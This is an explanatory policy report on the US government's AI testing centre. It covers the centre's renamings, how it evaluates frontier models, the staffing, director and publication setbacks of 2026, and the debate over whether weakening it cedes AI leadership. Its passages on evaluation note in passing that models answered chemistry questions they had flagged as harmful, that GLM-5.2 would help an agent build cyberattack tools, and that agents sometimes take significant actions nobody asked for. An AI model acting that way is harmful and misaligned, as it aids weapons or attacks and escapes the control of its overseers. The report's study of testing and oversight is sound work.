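# Would weakening the US AI safety body cede AI leadership to foreign governments?

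## The US testing centre and how it has been weakened

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It opened under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Donald Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In this report, "the US centre" means this office under any of its three names.

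Supporters of the centre hold that if the US government cuts or sidelines it, other governments will take over leadership in AI. Critics answer that government safety bodies would themselves cause the US to lose its lead. A third camp would keep the centre but focus it on national security and foreign competition. The Trump administration has weakened the centre in several ways since early 2025, so the supporters' prediction can partly be checked. Doing so requires knowing what the centre does, what it has lost, and what "leadership" means.

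### What the centre is

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It had about 3,400 employees at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Neither NIST nor the centre regulates anyone, and the centre cannot make a company submit a model, delay a release or repair a flaw.

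Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, defended that arrangement in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Existing regulators already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions. Her institute dealt with the frontier models behind those uses, the most capable of the day, and she thought it had to stay nimble because they were changing so quickly. Kelly described three jobs that support one another: testing models, publishing guidance and doing research. One early piece of guidance, a July 2024 draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, listed seven objectives and 21 best practices, all optional. A consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations contributed expertise.

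Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press (2026) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its funding for 2026 is nearer $15 million because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That sum comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that favours a stronger centre.

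### How an evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. No law requires developers to take part, so the process starts with a company voluntarily agreeing to give government scientists early access. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre in this way since the Biden administration.

The evaluators next decide what they want to learn, which must be more specific than whether a model is dangerous. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits the work to unclassified evaluations and to demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Within one of those areas, the evaluators pick benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Then they run the tests, analyse the scores and report them. NIST's *Towards Best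 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the centre opened for comment in early 2026, describes this sequence.

Building the benchmark is much of the difficulty. DualChem, which the centre developed with the company Scale AI, consists of 600 chemistry questions that experts chose because the same procedure could produce something useful or something harmful. Scale kept the data private because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. More troublingly, models that identified a question as potentially harmful still answered it most of the time, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits.

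Agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer without further prompting, need closer inspection. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that an agent could book the right flight despite making a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators therefore have to read the whole sequence of actions.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best recent public example of testing a finished product. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. Z.ai had already released it, so this was not a pre-deployment test, but it shows the method. The evaluators ran GLM-5.2 and American reference models through the same tasks and placed them on one scale, where a gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an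 even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval.

CAISI (2026) reported that, in separate tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models and would help an agent develop cyberattack tools. It seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules) and agent hijacking (takeover of an agent by a third party) better than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre added that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

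If a developer has not yet released a model, it receives the test results and decides what to fix, and the centre can only advise.

### Money without a legal mandate

The US centre has an appropriation from Congress but no authorisation of its own. An appropriation gives a government office money, normally a year at a time, while an authorisation is a statute that gives it a legal basis and duties.

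Its duties came instead from Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. In July 2026, Transformer reported that there was still no statute setting out the centre's responsibilities, although one of that year's bills would do so.

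Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. The institute survived because the cancellation removed the instruction but did not close the office. From then on, it existed at the discretion of the commerce secretary and the White House, who could rename it, change its tasks or remove its head without a vote in Congress, and have since done all three.

### From creation to the first renaming

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The first serious threat to it came in February 2025. Early that month Kelly announced that she was leaving, and the Trump administration did not invite the institute's staff to the international AI summit in Paris. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss probationary workers at NIST, generally people in their first year, and that the number might reach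 500. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the institute "effectively done for".

That judgement was wrong. Both outlets were describing a plan, and both hedged. Axios, for example, wrote of cuts "if they go through". Neither established that the dismissals took place at the institute, and the office did not empty. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its advisers that the body would continue to operate within the agency. A year later Transformer found it still testing frontier models, with Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher whom Kelly had recruited, still in charge of safety work. The February 2025 layoffs are better treated as a threat that the administration did not carry out in full, if at all, although arguments about the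 centre often present them as fact.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, with a task list that leaned towards security threats and foreign competitors. A week earlier, he had said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the core mission under another name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the change "more than cosmetic". MacKenzie was more accurate about the testing itself, since the centre stayed in NIST and kept its agreements with developers.

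### What the centre lost in 2026

An office can lose money, staff, leadership, the freedom to publish, independence or influence. At the centre, these have not all changed in the same direction, though its supporters tend not to distinguish between them.

The administration has not cut the centre's budget, and with the loan the centre has more to spend in 2026 than its regular appropriation, though its funding is small for the job. Staffing losses are harder to judge. The Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number, and Transformer puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the centre's. The centre is thinly staffed, but neither report shows that anyone stripped it of staff.

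The centre has lost two directors since April 2026. That month it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting from June. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months, and officials confirmed his resignation on 20 July. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The centre needs someone whose main job is to speak for it, because it depends on companies' goodwill and no law protects it.

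On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Hindustan Times reprint attributes the deletion to instructions from the White House. In June, according to the same reporting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on testing. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

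The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than a month after the order to stop, so the halt was not total. It is unclear whether officials had exempted Chinese models or temporarily relaxed the order. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in late November the centre's page still featured the July assessment among its news. The centre has kept publishing guidance documents, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But the centre has largely stopped publishing assessments of particular models, which were the only product outsiders could use to compare them.

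Secrecy has also spread beyond the centre. In early November the White House cyber office refused to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The autumn renaming also raises the question of independence, because it was a sign of how closely NIST now follows the president's lead. Trump adopted the phrase "super intelligence" in September. By 30 September, NIST's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, and the centre was using its new name by mid-October. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to the president and his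 chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. This would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the Journal's reporting that the White House intervened over the director in April, the announcement in May and the assessments in June. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, and both effects are possible.

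The centre's most disputed loss is its influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the government also helped delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to these events. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's technology could do and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. The centre also seems to have tested one of the models days before the model went offline, but the decisions resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president. A national-security memorandum that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention the centre there. Transformer adds that the safety documents for these models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the centre with none. This is weak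 evidence at best, because companies choose what to publish.

The centre has never had much formal power, and even in 2024 nobody had to follow its advice. But in 2026 the government began making large decisions about individual models, mostly without involving the office it had set up to understand them.

By early December nothing had reversed any of this. The centre's newest item on NIST's news page was a draft guide to measuring uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. Comments on the draft were due by 22 February 2027. The page did not mention a permanent director.

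### What still works

Much of the centre's work continues, including its partnerships and the testing it does in private. Under a March 2026 agreement, it helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate AI tools for federal agencies before and after deployment, as Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*. During 2026 it also worked with the UK institute and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

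In October the centre joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices, from monitoring and shutdown to notifying the government, for companies whose agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. This collaboration suggests that the security agencies have not simply pushed the centre aside, though the National Security Agency already had its own Super Intelligence Security Center.

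NIST also does AI work outside the centre. In July a different division launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August the agency published a draft of a broader method for evaluating AI across different fields, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It is also revising its standard guidance on responding to computer incidents to cover AI, after a workshop with more than 400 participants (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). Any assessment of whether the United States can still measure AI systems should therefore cover all of NIST, although these programmes do not obviously replace the centre's early access to unreleased models.

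### Four meanings of "AI leadership"

In its most familiar sense, AI leadership means having the best models. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre judged the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, a Chinese one, to be about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, which suggests an American lead of roughly six months.

A country can also lead in AI by having the most users and customers. Five Democratic senators warned in an August 2026 letter that the government's unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive away buyers at home and abroad, who "may hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models instead" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). These buyers may well choose a weaker model because they expect it to remain available.

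At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick said he wanted American standards for AI that "the world heeds". The Trump administration now tends to treat influence over standards as a by-product of commercial success. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states that "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". That could be false, because a country might sell the most AI while its companies work to tests that someone else designed.

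Finally, a government can lead in what it knows about AI systems. In February 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, then head of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that cutting the institute would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needs to spot nuclear and biological risks. A former Commerce Department official made a similar point to Axios about losing sight of the most powerful models. This kind of leadership can be largely separate from the others, as in Britain, which has a much better funded institute than the US but far fewer leading AI companies.

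These four things can change independently. If the centre closed, no American model would become worse, but the government would know less about the next one. Yet both camps use the single word "leadership" for all four. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was defending an agency that measures things and writes standards when he called cuts at NIST, "the agency responsible for maintaining American AI leadership", a gift to China. Vice President JD Vance was talking about a race to build AI when he told the Paris summit that its future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

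## The case that weakening the centre hands leadership to other countries

In 2024, when the US centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, its supporters asked Congress to authorise it. Their main worry was that no law protected it, and they said that without authorisation the country could lose its leadership to foreign governments that were building their own institutes. By "leadership" they mostly meant influence over how people measure AI, though they readily extended the argument to commercial success.

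### The two letters

On 29 July 2024 more than 45 companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees that oversee NIST. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as the Free Software Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter control of AI. They wrote that without an AI safety institute, "the US risks ceding leadership to other countries (allies and adversaries alike)" that were already working on AI metrics, definitions, standards and testbeds (facilities for testing systems under controlled conditions). The Senate Commerce Committee included the passage in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, a press release from the week it took up the Senate bill.

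On 21 October more than 60 organisations, this time including Anthropic, Google, chipmakers and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress to ask for a law before the end of the year. They argued that the US could lead international efforts through its own institute or risk "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology". Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that helped to organise the letter, spoke more loosely in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, saying Congress could make sure the country did not get "left behind in the global AI race". Conflating writing the rules with winning the race has weakened the argument ever since.

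The signatories were backing two bills. S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young, would have written the institute into law. H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have authorised $10 million for NIST to set up an AI centre and a supporting consortium, according to the Congressional Budget Office (*H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024)). The institute already received that much, so the House bill would mainly have made it permanent.

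Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. The House committee had approved its bill on 11 September 2024, the last action recorded in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Senate committee had sent S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, the last action recorded in U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Senators reintroduced their bill in February 2026, MeriTalk reported. In June the House committee unanimously approved a successor, H.R. 9363, with $20 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

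### The argument step by step

The letters are short and leave several steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will write the tests and standards for advanced AI, whether or not the US government takes part. This concerns influence over standards.
2. Early work shapes what follows, so a country that starts late has to use other people's definitions and methods. This also concerns influence over standards.
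3. Whoever writes the tests and standards gains an advantage. This connects standards to adoption and sales.
4. Neither companies nor the rest of NIST can take the centre's place. This concerns standards and, above all, what the government itself knows.

If all four premises hold, weakening the centre shifts influence over standards to other countries, along with some commercial benefit. None of the premises is about which country has the best models.

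If the US centre did less testing of AI models, other countries would probably write the tests, but no single country might take the lead. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said her country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security and publish its best practice on evaluating models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic policy, published a warning in summer 2026 that companies could face a patchwork of competing national tests. In that case the US would lose influence without any other country gaining much.

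The claim about early work is weaker, because AI tests go out of date. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) gives OpenAI models' scores on a set of PhD-level questions. GPT-4 scored 36% in 2023, o1 passed human experts with 77% a year later, and GPT-5 reached 85% in 2025. A government that had written that test in 2023 would have had little influence from it by 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a much larger centre, expects good evaluation suites to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for any test that models can master. Testing software, vocabulary and working relationships probably last longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that non-profits around the world now use the UK institute's evaluation tools. People who have learned one set of tools tend to keep using it.

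The signatories asserted that writing standards is an advantage but explained little about why. The July group did give one reason, which is that companies that help write a standard are more likely to be able to follow it without too much burden. The Institute for Progress wants American standards to become "the global default" so that American companies can succeed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sees federal legislation as the foundation for an international framework under US leadership. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, cites a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Other countries would accept those rules because they wanted the models. If so, technical strength produces influence over standards, which is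 close to the reverse of what the argument in the 2024 letters requires.

Supporters make a good case that companies could not do the centre's job. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that self-reporting and ad hoc consultation cannot supply sustained, independent assessments or coordinate an emergency response. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no private firm can replicate. However, the centre limits itself to unclassified evaluations, and OpenAI asks policymakers to give it access to classified computing, among other things, so the argument from classified resources supports a centre with capabilities that the current one lacks.

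Supporters have a weaker answer to the objection that the rest of NIST could do the centre's work. NIST published its AI risk management framework and its privacy framework before the centre existed, and it has tested facial recognition since 2017. It could keep writing voluntary standards if the centre closed, but it would find it much harder to replace the centre's specialists and their early access to unreleased models.

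The July signatories warned about a country "without an organization like" the institute, but the US still has one. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) makes an argument that fits the present situation better, which is that the US will be at a disadvantage if other institutes simply have more resources. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association made the same argument in February 2026, in a statement collected in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). He said the UK institute had ten times the centre's staff and funding. The funding figure is roughly right if the centre's loan is excluded, but the staffing figure looks far too high compared with Transformer's "more than three times".

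### Trust, adoption and leadership

The July signatories also made a commercial argument, quoting the institute's slogan: "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". Leadership here means having the most users and customers. Many businesses want to use AI but cannot judge whether a model is reliable, and a small firm cannot afford to design its own tests. If a neutral body decides how to measure reliability, buyers worry less and American suppliers sell more.

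Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review will "scare away individual and institutional customers". It cites facial recognition as a precedent. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, and buyers use the rankings to compare products.

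The facial recognition precedent is useful but only partly fits. A facial recognition algorithm does one job and its answers are right or wrong, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and the centre concentrates on a few severe dangers. So a retailer who learns that a model refuses to help with chemical weapons still does not know whether it will process refunds correctly.

The evidence the July signatories cited has the same weakness. In a December 2023 survey of small businesses, 52% named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. Those are real obstacles, but testing frontier models for dangerous abilities removes neither. NIST's privacy framework, which the signatories praised in the same letter, addresses data privacy more directly. The survey is therefore a better argument for NIST as a whole than for the centre.

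Members of the Trump administration accept part of this reasoning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that standards from NIST and the centre would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). But an assessment can earn customers' trust and give them a reason to buy only if they can see the results. By this argument, the June 2026 order to stop publishing did more damage than the small budget.

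Some supporters also argue that a disaster would destroy trust in AI. Egan, Michaels and Withers compare AI with nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back development for decades. They call risk management "a prerequisite" for progress, because a catastrophe could turn the public against the whole technology. This is a serious reason to test models, but it less clearly supports the claim that another country would take the lead. Chernobyl damaged confidence in reactors far beyond the Soviet Union, and an AI disaster could likewise slow adoption everywhere without much changing how countries rank.

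### A government that cannot judge the models

In 2026 supporters increasingly argued that the government needs its own testers to inform its decisions. Officials have to judge whether a Chinese model is safe to use in critical infrastructure, how far ahead American companies are, and when an open-weight model becomes too dangerous to release. Without their own testers, they must rely on the developers or guess.

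The Institute for Progress bases its case on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. The think tank estimates the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it in this area, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president requested $27 million for the centre in the 2027 budget.

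In June OpenAI separately asked Congress to authorise and fund the centre, give it flexible hiring powers and build it into "the world's premier institution for frontier AI evaluation". It was especially worried that policymakers have little visibility into recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI wrote in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* that officials should not have to make decisions "in the dark". In July Kratsios also told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

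The same concern appeared in February 2025, when reports of cuts at NIST first circulated. Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri's *Time* essay, *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, urged the president to refocus the institute on national security instead of gutting it. They wanted the government to find dangerous capabilities in advanced models before adversaries could exploit them.

I find no good reply to the basic claim that a government without testers knows less. But the centre existed during the scramble over Mythos in 2026, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. More money would have bought more tests without making decision-makers listen to the testers.

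### Losing to Britain and losing to China

The July signatories grouped allies and adversaries together, while Brad Carson named only one adversary in his "gift to China" remark. The harm would be very different if the US lost leadership to an ally rather than an adversary.

If British officials design the leading tests, the US loses some say over what the tests cover but keeps much of the benefit. The UK institute publishes its methods and has an agreement to share research with the US centre. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before release. Americans who use GPT-5 benefited from that work. The drawback is that the US would depend on another government's priorities, and Kendall's talk of middle powers shaping a technology dominated by the US and China suggests Britain has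 aims of its own. The European Union poses a harder problem because its AI Act is binding law, and complying with it could cost American companies more than any voluntary British test.

Chinese control over the tests would be worse. Brookings notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, follows its government's content rules by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square. A Chinese state tester would have little reason to count that as a fault, or to publicise a hidden backdoor in a Chinese product. If other countries relied on its verdicts, American security could suffer along with American sales.

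But closing the US centre would not by itself make other governments turn to China. Indonesia, for example, could ask Britain or Japan for an outside opinion on a model. Neither letter explains why China in particular would gain. Carson's remark makes more sense as a comment on NIST as a whole. Meyer noted that the reported dismissals also threatened the staff who ran subsidies for American semiconductor factories. The US competes directly with China in that industry.

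### Influence over standards without the best models

Losing influence over testing would not necessarily mean the US had lost its technical lead. CEPA judges the UK institute to be "out ahead" in testing, but the institute made its name testing American models. The US still builds the best models, even with its own centre sidelined.

Supporters of the centre often attribute the American lead in AI largely to other factors. Egan, Michaels and Withers credit the private sector. They report that US private investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure, and that the US has about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI. The *Time* essay is mostly about electricity, chips, exports and the theft of models, and discusses the institute only near the end. It is very unlikely that an office with $10 million a year produced that lead, or that weakening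 the office would end it quickly.

The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, saw advantages on both sides in *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*. It said that the American tolerance for risk had been better for innovation and that the EU's centralised caution had set Europe back, but that public trust might still give a country a competitive advantage. Supporters of the case that weakening the centre cedes leadership can fairly reply that they are talking about keeping a lead over many years. But this makes their prediction very hard to refute, because any year in which the US stays ahead may be too early to judge it.

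Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a more modest claim to Meyer in February 2025, that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Her claim does not imply that closing it would put another country ahead.

### The companies that signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models of the kind the institute was set up to test, and each signed at least one of the letters asking Congress to make it permanent. They would have had little reason to do so if they feared the institute would make them lose to foreign rivals. Their support is good evidence that they did not expect voluntary testing to seriously harm them.

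Companies' support for the institute is weak evidence that the country would lose its lead without it. A company can want a government tester because a favourable report reassures customers, and because a voluntary standard that it helped to write may prevent a stricter law. Critics go further and call this regulatory capture. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would both burden and benefit the company. It would make evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before release, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Under the proposal, Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

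Universities and safety campaigners also signed, so self-interest does not explain the whole coalition. The coalition has also changed, and none of the six large developers was among the 26 organisations that asked Congress in April 2026 for more money for NIST and the centre. A missing signature need not mean opposition, as OpenAI's request less than two months later shows.

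## The case that a safety body itself costs the country its lead

Critics argue that if OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed in support of a permanent government safety office, it probably serves those companies. They say it will burden smaller rivals and eventually slow the whole American industry, to China's benefit. By "leadership" they mean having the best models and the most customers. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this argument in July 2024, and members of the Trump administration have since repeated much of it.

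### Cruz's two roads

Cruz spoke on 31 July 2024, as the committee prepared to vote on S. 4178, the bill to write the institute into law. In his prepared remarks, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he contrasted close official supervision of AI companies, as in Europe, with the freedom to take risks that American entrepreneurs had in the early days of the internet. He credited that freedom with making the US economy nearly 50% larger than the European Union's within three decades.

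Cruz then described how the US might take the wrong road. In his account, AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in the government to write the frameworks, and applaud when officials create a new bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator and turns the rules to its own advantage. Large companies would be safe from competition, he said, while China watched Congress do "the work of handicapping the American AI industry for it".

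Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, had made a similar case to a House subcommittee earlier in 2024. He said that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was hard to name any from Europe. He credited the US success to Congress and the Clinton administration, which made freedom to innovate the default in the 1990s. Biden's executive order, he argued, instead treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

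The comparison with Europe is weak evidence against the centre. Europe also has less venture capital and a more fragmented market, and its rules on privacy, digital markets and AI are binding laws, whereas the US centre has never been able to impose anything similar. NIST was also writing standards throughout the decades of American success. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, called government standard-setting with industry "the main reason why we lead in innovation today", as quoted in Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024), though her claim is as hard to prove as Cruz's.

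Cruz agreed with the centre's supporters that influence over international standards matters. He said China was influencing standards bodies to get ahead, and he praised a bill meant to counter this. But he did not think a safety institute was the way to gain that influence.

### The amendments

Cruz's most sweeping amendment would have rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. It failed 14 to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The institute's duties came from the order, but S. 4178 would have based them on a statute instead, so the amendment would mainly have affected the order's instructions to other agencies.

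Another amendment would have required Congress to approve any technology agreement with a foreign government. This could have affected the institute, which had a research agreement with its British counterpart. Cruz feared that officials would use such agreements to bring in EU rules without going through Congress. Cantwell agreed that Congress should hear more about the agreements but wanted to keep the flexibility to make alliances. The amendment failed.

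The committee also refused to remove a requirement for environmental impact assessments, which Cruz said would surrender the race to China. Nextgov attributed the requirement to S. 4178, although the version that reached the full Senate lists no section on the subject. Another failed amendment would have limited a separate AI bill to high-impact uses such as critical infrastructure and national security.

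One of the two amendments that passed told the president to bar federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess its effects on different groups, Transformer reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought the amendment would gut both Biden's order and future federal action on AI. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats said the chair had accepted it to avoid delay and expected later chances to fix the bill, according to IT Brew.

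Nextgov described the other successful amendment as banning people with links to large technology companies from helping to develop AI policy. But the text Congress published in December has a section called "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows", which suggests that senators settled for checks on visiting staff.

None of these amendments would have stopped the institute from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Most of the fighting was over bias, foreign agreements and Biden's order. MeriTalk reported that Cruz still complained the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", but the committee approved it by voice vote. The bill's sponsors included the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker.

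### An office that Congress did not create

Paul Winfree, who worked on budget policy in Trump's first White House, added a legal objection in an October 2024 National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He wrote that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it, and that the Biden administration had diverted $10 million from a fund for upgrading government technology. He also wrote that the institute "appears" to have benefited from $337 million meant for rural broadband, but he did not show that the money reached it.

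Winfree was right that no statute created the institute, but wrong to call it a regulator. His complaint about funding is largely out of date, because the centre now has an appropriation.

Supporters reply that if the problem is a missing law, Congress should pass one. The bill that Young and Cantwell brought back in February 2026 would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). A 2026 draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office would also establish the centre. Such a law would answer the legal complaint, which stands until Congress acts. It would not satisfy Winfree, who urged Congress to reject any attempt to write the institute into law because he believed the industry had captured it.

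### Who gains from a safety office

Vice President JD Vance made the regulatory capture argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology (R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). He added that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask who benefits (Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). The US did not sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries, including China, had endorsed (Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

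A large developer could capture a testing office without anyone breaking a rule. If it helps write a test around safeguards it already uses, it passes at no extra cost, while a rival that protects its models in another way has to rebuild its product or accept a poor score. The centre's own chemistry benchmark shows how much a partner company can control. Scale AI keeps the questions private for good reason, but this means outsiders cannot check whether they are fair.

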